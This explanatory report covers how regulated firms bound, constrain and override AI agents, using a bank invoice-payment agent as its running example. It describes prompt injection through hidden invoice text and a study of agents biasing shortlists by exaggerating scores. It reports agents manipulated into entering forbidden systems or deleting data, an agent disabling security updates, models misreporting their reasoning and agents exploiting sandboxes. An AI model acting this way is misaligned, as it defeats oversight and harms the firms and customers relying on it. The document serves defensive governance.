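# Autonomy limits, behavioural constraints and human override for AI agents in regulated sectors

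## What are AI agents, and what does it mean to bound, constrain and override them?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking several actions through software tools, without a person directing each step. Banks and insurers now use agents to investigate fraud, process claims and serve customers. Banking and insurance are regulated sectors, as are medicine and transport, which means that firms in them need permission to operate and answer to a supervisor. Before such a firm lets an agent act, it must decide what the agent may do without approval and how the agent must do it. It also needs a way for a person to stop the agent or reverse its actions.

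### How an agent works

Most recent agents are built around a large language model, a program that interprets instructions and produces text. Ordinary software, which engineers call scaffolding, surrounds the model. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, explains in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) that the model and scaffolding together let the agent plan, use tools and store a memory of earlier steps.

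The model receives a goal and writes a plan. It produces a request to use a tool, for instance to search a database or fill in a form. The scaffolding carries out the request and passes the result back to the model, which uses it to produce the next request. This cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that the goal has been met, or until something or someone stops it.

Suppose a bank uses an agent to pay its suppliers. On Monday the agent receives the goal of paying every invoice due that week. It opens the mailbox and finds a bill for £3,200 from a cleaning company. It searches the purchasing system, finds an order for the same amount, looks up the company's account number in the supplier register and enters the payment. Then it reads the confirmation and moves on to the next invoice. If it had found no order, it might have written to the department that hired the cleaners and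 waited for a reply, even though no programmer had specified that step.

A scoring model given the same invoice would only return a number, such as a 4 per cent chance of fraud. A chatbot might write that the invoice looks correct and recommend payment, but a clerk would still have to pay it. The DRCF reserves the word "agent" for systems that use what they find to carry out a task of several steps, so a chatbot that only looks things up does not qualify. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, describes the change in finance as a move from automating single predictions to automating whole workflows, which run from gathering information to acting on it and watching the outcome. A wrong score does harm only if somebody acts on it, but when the whole workflow is automated, a wrong account number at the agent's third step goes straight into the payment at its fourth.

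### Limits, constraints and overrides

An autonomy limit sets what an agent may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what it may never do. For example, a bank might let its agent pay invoices of up to £5,000 from suppliers already in the register, require a manager's approval above that sum, and never let the agent change a supplier's account number.

A behavioural constraint is a rule about how the agent acts within that limit. The bank might require the agent to match each invoice to an order before paying it, which makes mistakes less likely. It might also require the agent to hold payments in a queue until five o'clock instead of sending them at once, which leaves time to catch mistakes. Neither rule changes which invoices the agent may pay.

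A person overrides the agent by rejecting, changing, pausing, stopping or undoing what it does. A manager who refuses a £9,000 payment overrides the agent, and so does a clerk who removes an item from the queue or asks the receiving bank to return money already sent.

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold:

- Suppose that an administrator has by mistake given the agent permission to edit the supplier register. A fraudster emails a new account number for the cleaning company, and the agent enters it. The autonomy limit has failed. The agent still matches the invoice to an order and still queues the payment, and a clerk who notices the new number can cancel it in time.
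- On another day the agent skips the matching step and queues the same £3,200 invoice twice. Each payment is under £5,000 and goes to a known supplier, so the limit has held. The behavioural constraint has not. A clerk sees the duplicate and deletes it.
- On a third day the agent does everything correctly, but at four o'clock the bank learns that a supplier has collapsed and will never deliver the goods. A clerk presses the stop button. The button shuts down the agent but not the queue, which belongs to a different system, and at five the money leaves. Here the override failed, although the agent had kept to its limit and its constraints.

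A bank that had tested only the £5,000 threshold would have found none of these faults.

### Capability and authority

Capability is what an agent is able to do, and authority is what the firm permits it to do. The two can easily differ. If the invoice agent logs in with the credentials of the head of accounts, it is able to pay £2 million, whatever its written instructions allow. Authority can also exceed capability. For example, the bank may authorise the agent to process handwritten invoices that the agent cannot read reliably.

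A test at a large life insurance company illustrates the first kind of gap. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that testers found they could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files. Telling an agent not to enter a system limits only its authority, while withholding the password limits what it can do. Withholding the password is an example of what security engineers call least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access and permissions its task needs.

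Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, draw a related distinction between autonomy, which is how far a system acts without human involvement, and agency, which is what it can perceive and affect through the tools and data its designers connect to it. Agency in this sense is close to capability but leaves out skill. A model that can write a flawless payment order has no agency over payments until somebody connects it to the payment system.

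One scale of agency has five levels. A system at the lowest level only reasons about text that a person supplies. At the second level it can use safe internal tools, and at the third it can read outside sources without changing them. The fourth level covers changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts, and the fifth covers those that are hard to undo, such as payments and entries in official records. In a hospital, a draft prescription that a doctor can still amend would be at the fourth level, and an order sent to the pharmacy would be closer to the fifth.

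Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, not of the person who authorises it. A manager's signature on a £9,000 payment determines who is accountable for it, but does not make the money easier to recover.

### Forms of human oversight

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, lists six common forms of oversight. The definitions below follow the June consultation draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), voluntary guidance that the board finalised in October. The right-hand column applies each form to the invoice agent.

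| Form | What it means | On the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person approves every decision before it takes effect | A clerk releases each payment |
| AI in the loop | Other AI tools help people with the watching, and people stay in control | A second model flags unusual payments and a clerk looks into them |
| Human on the loop | The agent acts alone, and a person steps in periodically or when needed | A clerk handles only the invoices that the agent could not match |
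| Human in command | People set the degree of autonomy and the limits, and manage the overall effect | The finance director sets the £5,000 threshold and reviews the results each quarter |
| Kill switch | A person halts the system or restricts what it does | The operations desk stops all payments, or lets the agent only prepare drafts |
| Contestability | People whom a decision affects can appeal and obtain redress | A supplier disputes a rejected invoice and an employee decides afresh |

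A firm can use several of these at once. For example, a finance director may be in command of an agent that needs a clerk's approval only for large payments. The FSB suggests human in the loop for decisions where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim, and human in command for highly autonomous systems such as agents. A kill switch can stop an agent completely or hand its work back to people in stages. Unlike the others, contestability is usually started by someone outside the firm, such as a customer who appeals against a refused loan.

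The labels describe where a person stands in the process, but the person's presence may not change anything. According to the FSB, oversight is effective only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A clerk who must release 900 payments before lunch has the authority to intervene, but probably little ability or incentive to do so.

### What regulation presupposes

Rules differ by sector, but most regulated sectors rely on four things: a licence, named people who answer for the work, records of what happened, and redress for those it harms. The rules developed around decisions that people made, either alone or with the help of fairly predictable machines. AI agents make all four somewhat harder to apply.

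A public authority grants a licence after examining whether a firm or professional is competent and has proper controls. An AI agent has no licence of its own and works under the firm's. Its behaviour may change after the firm has examined it, because the model's supplier can release a new version. The FSB warns that performance may worsen after such a change, which can be difficult or impossible to reverse. Even an unchanged model's behaviour is partly random. In one of the FSB's illustrative cases, a language model error could lead an agent to repeat tasks, do them in the wrong order or go beyond its assigned work.

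The second support is personal responsibility. UK financial rules, for example, make named senior managers accountable for particular parts of a firm's business. The DRCF notes that an agent's independence does not reduce the organisation's duty to comply with the law. However, it becomes harder to find out who could have prevented a given mistake. One company may have built the model, another may have built the agent, and a third may have set the agent's permissions. Safin and Balta observe that the chain between a decision and a human decision-maker grows longer and more opaque as agents act more independently.

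Records matter because supervisors and courts usually review an agent's actions after the event. The FSB suggests that firms document the agent's reasoning at each decision, the data and tools it used, and the final outcome. The reasoning is the weakest evidence of these. In another of the board's illustrative cases, an insurer takes account of research showing that a language model may describe one series of steps while following another. The payment system's own log of transfers does not depend on the model's account of its reasons.

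Finally, redress requires that someone can find the decision, explain it and correct it. The DRCF says a person may struggle to contest, for example, an agent's decision to refuse a refund or to share a customer's data with another company. The firm can still pay the refund late, but it cannot undo the data sharing.

The four UK regulators in the DRCF agree that existing law applies to agents, and that duties of fairness, transparency and consumer protection still apply.

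### What agents do now

In March 2026 the DRCF sorted AI services into five levels of autonomy. A "tool" does only what a user asks at that moment. An "assistant" plans a few steps but leaves the final action to the user, and an "operator" completes a defined piece of work once a person has authorised it. The top two levels are the "collaborator", which starts and coordinates work itself but needs approval for high-impact decisions, and the "autonomous actor", which needs little human help. The DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant and operator levels and regarded the top two as still largely theoretical. This assessment reflects what organisations had deployed by then, and models have become considerably more capable since.

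The most detailed example from banking is an agent that a large international bank, which the FSB does not name, uses to look continuously for new patterns of fraud and propose rules for detecting them. The bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The FSB credits it with contributing to a fall of more than 20 per cent in fraud losses in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period of 2025, but the comparison cannot show how much of the fall was due to the agent. A "human in the loop" can act at different points in a process. Here, people approve the rules but do not individually approve the millions of payments that the rules screen each day.

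The DRCF describes how Allianz uses seven specialised agents to process insurance claims for spoiled food. The agents gather evidence from several sources and work together on a single claim. The FSB's survey covers medicine only through health insurance.

Firms are more careful where agents could move money. In June 2026, the FSB found little evidence that anyone was using generative AI, which produces new text or images, for fully autonomous trading, though firms were exploring agents that scan news, generate trading signals and prepare orders. In two of its illustrative cases, the firm keeps its first agents away from financial transactions or accounts. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, however, major banks are increasingly building agents into payment workflows as well as fraud detection. Both accounts can be true if the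 agents mostly check and prepare payments that people or older systems then release. Gong similarly expects agents in the near future to act as supervised co-pilots, as monitors, or as executors within narrow bounds. An agent that pays invoices of up to £5,000 on its own would be in the last group.

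## How is it decided what an agent may do on its own?

The firm that deploys an agent decides what the agent may do on its own, one kind of action at a time. Its staff list the actions the agent could take and rate the harm each could do. They use these ratings to set the autonomy limit, sorting the actions into those the agent may take freely, those that need approval and those that are forbidden. For actions that involve an amount of money, they also set a threshold, such as the invoice agent's £5,000.

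### Listing and rating the actions

The list of actions has to cover everything the agent's tools make possible, which is usually more than the job requires. An agent that can send email to query an invoice can also email the supplier register to a stranger. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) provides a ready-made list of twelve classes, from A1, reading data without changing anything, to A12, creating further agents or giving them credentials. Drafting text for a person is A3, contacting a customer is A7, and a bounded transaction such as blocking a card is A8. For each agent, the firm records which classes it permits and which it explicitly prohibits.

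The staff then rate each action. The published methods give reversibility a lot of weight. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI models that write and test software, ranks it above every other criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into five classes of reversibility, R0 to R4, and requires human approval by default for anything from R2 upwards. However, it does not treat reversibility as a substitute for severity. A bank can unblock a card in a minute, but by then the customer may have missed a flight. An action may also be reversible only in theory, for example if undoing it depends on a backup that nobody has made.

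The reach of an action and the sensitivity of the data involved need separate ratings. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) checks whether an action affects anyone besides the user and whether it gives another party lasting access to a system. A firm can withdraw that access later, but the other party will still know any sensitive data they have read.

The time available for review can by itself rule out human approval. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time in which a decision must be made with the time a competent person needs to review it. If a card payment must clear in a second and an analyst needs five minutes to review it, nobody can approve each payment, so the bank must either let the agent act alone or not automate the decision. The paper's two other criteria are whether a check independent of the model exists and whether an adversary can influence what the agent reads. The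 invoice agent is exposed to such influence because anyone can email it a bill.

Applied to the invoice agent, the ratings might look like this:

| Action | Possible harm | Can the bank undo it? | Reach outside the bank | Data | Time for review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | Very small | Yes | None | Commercial | Days | Free |
| Pay a known supplier up to £5,000 | Up to £5,000 | Easily until five o'clock | Money leaves | Bank details | Hours | Free |
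| Pay a known supplier more than £5,000 | Large | Easily until five o'clock | Money leaves | Bank details | Hours | Approval |
| Email a supplier its payment history | Leak if the address is wrong | No | Data leave | Commercial | Days | Approval |
| Change a supplier's account number | Every later payment to that supplier | The number, but not the payments | Money may go to a fraudster | Bank details | Days | Forbidden |

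The two kinds of payment differ only in size. The £5,000 figure reflects how much the bank is prepared to lose through one mistake and does not come from the ratings.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying the prohibitions first, then the list of actions the agent may take on its own, and sending everything else to a person. An action nobody foresaw therefore goes to a person. The list matters because people who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex.

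The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Dayos, a company that automates business software, decided which internal IT requests an agent could handle alone. Dayos scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent alone handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent may not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

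The case includes reported savings of $121,000 a year in licence costs but no error rate. Dayos classes access requests as fully reversible and automates them, but it does not let the agent change permissions. Granting access can amount to changing a permission, so a request filed under the wrong category could skip review.

### The bounded-authority model

At the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, express the same three-way sorting as a formula:

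EDS = A_F(C_F(D))

- D is the decision space, meaning everything the agent could decide to do.
- C_F is the "constitutional filter". It removes whatever the firm's rules prohibit regardless of who authorises it. What remains is the permissible space, D′.
- A_F is the "authority filter". It keeps only the part of D′ that this agent may carry out at present, given its role, its authority profile and the risk of the situation.
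- EDS is the effective decision space, which holds the decisions that the agent can execute without escalation, that is, without handing them to a person.

A £3,200 payment to a known supplier passes both filters, so the agent makes it. A £9,000 payment passes the first filter but not the second, so it goes to a manager. A change of account number fails the first filter, so the agent cannot make it even with a manager's approval. If the bank learns of a fraud campaign, it can stop the agent from making any payments by narrowing A_F, without rewriting its prohibitions.

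For actual operation, the Santander researchers recommend determining A_F from a profile with eight dimensions: execution autonomy, decision scope, materiality (how much is at stake), reversibility, oversight latency (how long human oversight takes to respond), external exposure, data sensitivity and how critical the agent's tools are. They also describe five autonomy levels, from L0, where a person reviews every output before it takes effect, to L4, where people only audit afterwards and look into exceptions, but they regard these levels as a simplification for executives.

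De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues avoid a single risk score mainly because it can hide a serious risk behind several small ones. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose such a score. They rate an agent from 1 to 3 on autonomy, reversibility, "blast radius" (how far damage can spread) and how often its decision policy changes, then take a weighted average. A score of 2.5 or more would make controls such as a kill switch mandatory. If a bank weights the four ratings equally, a payment agent that scores 3 for autonomy, 3 for blast radius, 2 for reversibility and 1 for change averages 2.25. The controls would not be mandatory for this agent, because its low rating for change brings the average below the threshold. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues would treat access to payments and the power to take irreversible actions as separate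 limits that low ratings elsewhere cannot offset.

This argument does not depend on the rest of their design, which they present as a research proposal, not as a system that Santander uses.

### Scales of autonomy

A single level is still easier to write into a policy than a profile, and many scales exist. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. The best-known later scale is the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for driving automation.

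Recent scales for AI agents measure different things. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which appears in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), adapts the levels of driving automation and focuses on how many tasks the system can perform. Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), name each level after the role that remains for the user. Mirsky's scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) depends partly on who decides when a person takes over. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement without numbering them.

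| Scale | Lowest level | Highest level | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 1: performs a single automated task | 5: performs all tasks without oversight | At least 2: a range of tasks |
| Feng and colleagues | 1: the user is an operator who directs every action | 5: the user is an observer | 4: the user is an approver |
| Mirsky | 0: follows hard-coded steps | 5: full autonomy in all conditions | 2: does well-defined sub-tasks alone |
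| De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues | L0: a person reviews all outputs | L4: people audit afterwards | L2: acts alone within tight boundaries |
| IMDA | The agent proposes and a person operates | The agent operates and a person observes | The agent operates and a person approves critical steps |

The same agent is at level 2 on one scale and level 4 on another, so a policy that permits "level 3 agents" is unclear unless it specifies the scale.

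On Mirsky's scale the invoice agent stays at level 2 because a fixed threshold triggers the referral to a manager. At level 3 the agent itself can decide when to hand control back, for instance when it cannot read an invoice reliably. *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) tested agents that could send email, run commands and manage files. The agents carried out such tasks alone but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence. Models have improved since, but the study is a good reason to set the important referral points in advance instead of leaving them to the agent.

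Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints, which always pause the work at a set step, from what they call escalation, where the agent decides when to pause. A firm can use checkpoints for known dangers and escalation for unusual cases.

According to *Defining AI Agents*, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so they do not establish how much authority an agent should have. The large enterprise described in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) therefore uses two five-level scales, one for capability and one for allowed autonomy. The capability rating informs how much autonomy an agent is allowed but does not determine it.

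### Ceilings on one action and on the total

Aldridge and Krawciw propose a fixed ceiling for agents that deal with customers, for example by authorising refunds or changing credit limits. An agent s may carry out an action a alone only if

v(a) ≤ κ(s)

where v(a) is the size of the action's consequence, usually in money, and κ(s) is the ceiling for that agent in that context. Actions with no price, such as suspending an account, need a score on a severity scale that the firm defines. Anything above the ceiling goes to a person, because automatic refusal could also harm the customer.

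The formula does not include the agent's confidence. An agent can be confident but wrong, such as when it reads a vague complaint as a request to close an account. A rule that let it act whenever it was 99 per cent sure would not catch that mistake. The ceiling limits the damage however sure the agent is. Aldridge and Krawciw still want a separate kill switch triggered by low confidence inside the model, since an agent may also be unsure about a small action.

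They recommend that the team that builds the agent should not be the only one to set the ceiling on its autonomy. They also recommend a lower ceiling when the agent's output is executed directly than when the agent only drafts an action for someone to confirm.

A ceiling per action does not limit the number of actions. With a £5,000 ceiling, the invoice agent could make 200 payments of £4,900 and move £980,000 without asking anybody. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore add a ceiling K(s) on the sum of all actions within a rolling time window. With a cap of £50,000 a day, and software that checks the total before each payment, the agent would stop after ten payments of £4,900, because an eleventh would raise the total from £49,000 to £53,900.

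The cap still misses several things:

- An agent that pays out £49,000 every working day never reaches the cap, but after twenty days it has moved the same £980,000.
- If the count restarts at midnight, the agent can pay £49,000 just before and £49,000 just after. A rolling 24-hour window closes this gap.
- Four agents with a cap each can together pay £196,000 in a day. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend a combined total where agents share a model or a payment system, since one faulty update could affect them all.
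- A leaked customer file adds nothing to a total in pounds unless the bank has given data sharing a severity score.
- A single £4,900 payment to a fraudster is within both limits.

The cap also delays legitimate payments. If the bank receives thirty genuine invoices of £4,900 on one day, twenty must wait for a person to review them. Raising the cap to £150,000 would let the agent pay all thirty, but would also triple what a faulty agent could lose in a day.

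### Singapore's framework

Singapore published its framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The announcement from the ministry, MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance for organisations that build their own agents or buy them. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

IMDA starts with three limits. An agent should have only the access it needs (least privilege). For example, a coding assistant that has the right documentation may not need web search. The agent should follow a standard procedure where one exists, instead of planning every step. The firm should also be able to take it offline and contain the damage if it malfunctions. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. IMDA prefers limits that software enforces to instructions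 that the model may not follow.

For human approval, the framework suggests four kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes decisions, such as final decisions in healthcare or law
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently or making a payment
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount

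Read strictly, the second item would require approval for every payment, but elsewhere the framework describes an arrangement in which only payments above a set amount need it. The invoice agent fits that arrangement but not the strict reading, and a bank that follows the guidance has to decide which to apply. IMDA advises blocking an agent's action if no approval policy covers it or no supervisor can be reached.

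Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the framework, as updated in May, now counts the use of third-party agents and system complexity as factors that make harm more likely. The framework also advises firms to monitor how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, since rare overrides and fast responses may be signs of automatic approval.

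In one of the new cases, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use and caps its total transfers at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. This cap is tighter than a round number, and it can stay close to the expected amount because payroll is predictable. A cap on supplier invoices has to leave more room for error because they vary more.

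### Power over the choice of options

Sorting actions in this way treats a recommendation as nearly harmless. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* places recommendations in class A4 and rates them fully reversible. This is true in the sense that a person can reject a recommendation, but the rating does not account for options the agent left out, which the person cannot choose.

In *Towards Selection as Power*, De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) use the term "selection power" for the influence an agent has when it generates the options, decides which ones a person sees or words the reasons for each. They divide autonomy into thinking, selecting and acting, and argue that a firm can leave thinking free but must restrict selecting and acting. They say that in many regulated fields, selection is often a greater source of risk than poor reasoning or badly chosen goals.

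Two of Singapore's cases show how an agent can influence a decision even when a person makes it. Bank of Singapore, part of the banking group OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on where a client's wealth came from. The agents decide nothing, and a person validates each memo. Even so, a reviewer who reads only the draft may never learn of a document that the agent overlooked. X0PA, a recruitment software company, has people approve both the shortlist and the final choice, and shows them the agent's scores and reasons. This helps with the candidates near the top, but a recruiter with 400 applications is unlikely to study the one ranked 350th. Human assistants who prepare shortlists have the same influence, but one agent may prepare every shortlist in the firm.

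De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz propose taking the selection of options away from the agent. A fixed program outside the agent's control draws up a deliberately long list of options. The agent scores them and gives reasons but cannot remove any. A second program discards options that break the rules and picks from the rest, partly at random. A final check shuffles the order of the picked options and blocks the result unless each one comes with arguments for and against.

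They tested this design on fifteen financial tasks with simulated attacks meant to bias the outcome. With all the safeguards on, 45 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Changing the order of the options never worked, but exaggerating the differences between scores worked in 83 per cent of attacks across all the set-ups. On average, the most favoured option's chance of reaching the person was 81 percentage points above an even share. This figure was between 79 and 83 in every reported variant that did not block all output, including those with one safeguard switched off.

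De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz conclude that their design prevents an agent from guaranteeing an outcome, but not from making it much more likely. The variants differed little, which suggests that no single safeguard spreads the choice much more evenly. As a simpler precaution, the recruiter could read a random sample of the rejected applications.

### Widening and narrowing the limits

Most firms start with narrow limits. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced AI coding agents in October 2025 for its own employees only, on less critical systems and without connections to external tools. It used the first phase to fix faults and prepare central monitoring. In the second phase, it is extending access to other government agencies, then contractors, and adding approved connections one at a time.

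Good results can justify removing a checkpoint. In a public-sector example from Safin and Balta, an agent sorted incoming documents and emailed them to the responsible office. At first, an expert had to confirm each one before it was sent. As accuracy improved, the designers limited expert review to cases where the classifier's confidence was low. A misdirected email usually does little harm, because the recipient can point out the mistake. The same change would be much riskier for payments, because an error made with high confidence would go through without review.

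A good record is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If an agent makes 300 payments without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That calculation assumes later payments resemble the earlier ones, so a clean record on 300 invoices of about £200 gives little indication of how the agent would handle one for £20,000.

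De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues therefore require a person to formally approve any increase in an agent's authority, and reject automatic promotion. The approval must be based on stress tests and, where the stakes are material, independent validation. The new authority expires after a set time unless the firm renews it, and the firm must be able to reverse the change.

An agent can be given less autonomy or suspended immediately after a violation, a shift in the behaviour of the firm's agents as a group, or repeated attempts to act at the edge of its limits. IMDA also advises firms to review an agent when its model, its tools, its business setting or the law changes. A small change to its instructions may need only a light check, while a new model may call for a full review, even if the agent has made no mistakes.

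## How are an agent's limits enforced while it works?

A limit can sit in four places: in the model's training and instructions, in the permissions on the agent's tools and data, in a program that checks each proposed action, and in the system that receives the action. Training and instructions only make a forbidden action less likely. The other three can block it whatever the model produces, but only if the firm can express the limit as a rule that software can test.

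### Training and instructions

A model's developer trains it to decline some requests. The firm then adds written instructions that the model receives with every task, such as "never change a supplier's account number". Instructions are easy to change and can cover matters that no simple program could test, for example the tone of a letter to a supplier.

Limits written as instructions are also easy to defeat. A language model reads the firm's instructions and the invoices it processes as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide a command in an invoice, which is called prompt injection. According to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which advises on cyber security, says the problem cannot be fixed and urges controls in the "harness", its word for the scaffolding around a model.

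Even without an attacker, instructions can fail because an agent follows them too literally. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries co-wrote, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. Instructions can also get lost during a long task. When the text grows too long for the model, the harness compresses the earlier parts and may omit a constraint.

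In its interim advice on agents, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests repeating critical instructions but warns "do not rely on prompting alone", and it gives the same warning about safeguards built into the model (Turner, *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*). The advice dates from 20 August 2026, and formal guidance will replace it (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

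### Identity and permissions

A firm can give an agent its own permissions only if the firm's systems can distinguish that agent from every other user. If the invoice agent logs in as the head of accounts, the system records every payment it makes under the head of accounts' name. ASD's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) recommends giving each agent an identity distinct from those of staff and other agents, and keeping a register of each agent's owner, purpose, credentials, tools, permissions and data. The joint guidance advises firms to deny access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from such a register.

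For an agent that works on behalf of a user, the manual limits permissions to what both parties hold:

effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions for this task

A clerk who is not allowed to make payments cannot make one through the invoice agent, and the agent cannot open salary files just because the finance director is using it.

The intersection rule protects against the "confused deputy", a trusted program that carries out a request its user had no right to make. In one example from the joint guidance, an agent that installs software updates has broad access to company devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting records that investigators might need. Under the rule, the system would refuse the deletion because the employee has no right to delete logs.

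If software checks permissions only when the agent starts, an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid. The joint guidance describes a customer support agent that relies on stored approvals after an attacker has taken over one of its components. The attacker uses those approvals to reach account functions and then the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking every request with a central policy service and using credentials that expire when the job is complete.

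A firm can also keep credentials away from the model. The NCSC suggests a proxy, a program that adds the password to a request after the request leaves the agent. A hidden command then cannot make the model reveal the password, because the model never receives it.

The NCSC advises running agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, and blocking all connections except those on an approved list. Its four levels of network restriction range from unrestricted access to no external network, with a model that runs locally. The invoice agent could not work at the strictest level, because it exchanges emails with suppliers. The NCSC also warns that an agent may find and exploit a weakness in the sandbox, so it recommends several layers of isolation.

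Permissions reliably block actions that an agent never needs. An agent without write access to the supplier register cannot change an account number unless the access control itself fails. Permissions help much less with actions that an agent needs only sometimes, because the same permission that lets it pay a £3,200 invoice also lets it pay that invoice twice.

### A program that checks each action

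A checking program handles such cases by looking at the details. The agent does not act directly but sends a proposal, and the program permits it, refers it to a person or denies it. The rule for the invoice agent might look like this:

```
to check a proposed payment:

    supplier = look up payment.supplier in supplier register
    order    = look up payment.order in purchasing system

    if either system fails to respond:
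        REVIEW
    if supplier does not exist
       or payment.account differs from supplier.account:
        DENY
    if order does not exist
       or order.supplier differs from payment.supplier
       or order.amount differs from payment.amount
       or a payment for this order is already queued or sent:
        REVIEW
    if payment.amount > £5,000
       or total of last 24 hours + payment.amount > £50,000:
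        REVIEW
    otherwise:
        PERMIT, and hold in queue until 17:00
```

The program reads the account number and the order from the bank's own systems and compares them with what the agent has proposed. If it accepted the agent's statement that an order existed, a hidden command could make the agent report an order that doesn't exist. ASD's manual recommends treating outside content as untrusted even after an agent has processed it, which would include an account number the agent has copied from an email into a table.

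The program also determines when a person must approve an action. The joint guidance reserves that decision for the system's designers or operators, not the agent. In September, ASD tightened the wording of its manual, which had recommended that AI applications flag for approval any actions the organisation defined as risky. The manual now recommends that they require approval before any sensitive or high-impact action.

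Small errors in such a program can let the agent exceed its limit. Suppose the agent has paid out £42,000 in the last 24 hours and submits two payments of £4,600 at the same moment. If the program checks both against the old total, each appears to bring it to £46,600, and both pass. Together they bring it to £51,200, which is over the limit. To prevent this, the program must add each payment to the total in the same step as the check.

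If the code and records are correct, every payment that goes through the program will satisfy the rule. The program does not affect payments made another way, for example if the agent also has a password for the bank's website. It will also allow a payment for a genuine order that a dishonest employee placed with a friend's company, because the rule does not cover that.

Firms can add more flexible checks to catch problems that no rule covers. The joint guidance suggests software that detects unusual behaviour and a second agent that compares new tasks with the firm's policy. The second agent can assess wording that a fixed rule cannot, but if it is also built on a language model, a hidden command that works on the first agent may also work on the second.

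### The receiving system

The payment system can enforce its own limits. It might reject any payment above £5,000 that lacks a manager's electronic signature. This limit applies however the payment reaches the system, even if someone uses a stolen password or the checking program is faulty. But the payment system usually has less information about the reason for a payment. It can read the amount and account number, but it may have no access to the order.

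The system that receives an agent's requests often belongs to someone else. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, counts merchants among the third parties that agents deal with. A firm cannot assume that a merchant's website will stop its agent from ordering too much. Merchants also need to allow for agents that don't keep to the buttons on the page. ASD (2026) warns providers of online services that agents might find and exploit vulnerabilities quickly and at scale. If a web page hides an option but the server still accepts the request, the limit only restricts users who use the page as intended.

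### One payment from proposal to log

Suppose the cleaning company's bill for £4,600 arrives by email at eleven o'clock. A fraudster has broken into the company's mailbox and added an instruction in white text to pay a new account. The injection works, and the agent proposes to pay the fraudster.

1. **Identity check.** The harness signs the proposal with the agent's own key. The bank's software finds the key in the register and identifies the invoice agent. It would reject an unknown key.
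2. **Permission check.** The software asks the policy service whether this agent may currently make payments for the accounts department. It may, so the proposal goes on.
3. **Behavioural rule.** The checking program finds that the account number differs from the one in the supplier register, and denies the payment. The agent receives the reason, looks up the registered number and submits a new proposal. This one matches the order and is within both ceilings, so the program permits it.
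4. **Execution.** The payment system confirms that the permit covers this exact amount and account, and holds the payment until five o'clock. It then checks the account number again, in case someone has changed the register since the morning, and sends the money.
5. **Log.** The software records both proposals, the result of each check and the transfer.

None of these checks detected the hidden text. The payment failed because the fraudster's account was not in the register. The denial is still useful evidence, and the joint guidance advises firms to prioritise reviewing cases where a control has blocked something. A person who looks at the email can warn the cleaning company about its mailbox. The fraudster may next phone a clerk and ask them to change the register. ASD's manual recommends that staff confirm who is asking through a separate trusted channel before changing bank details.

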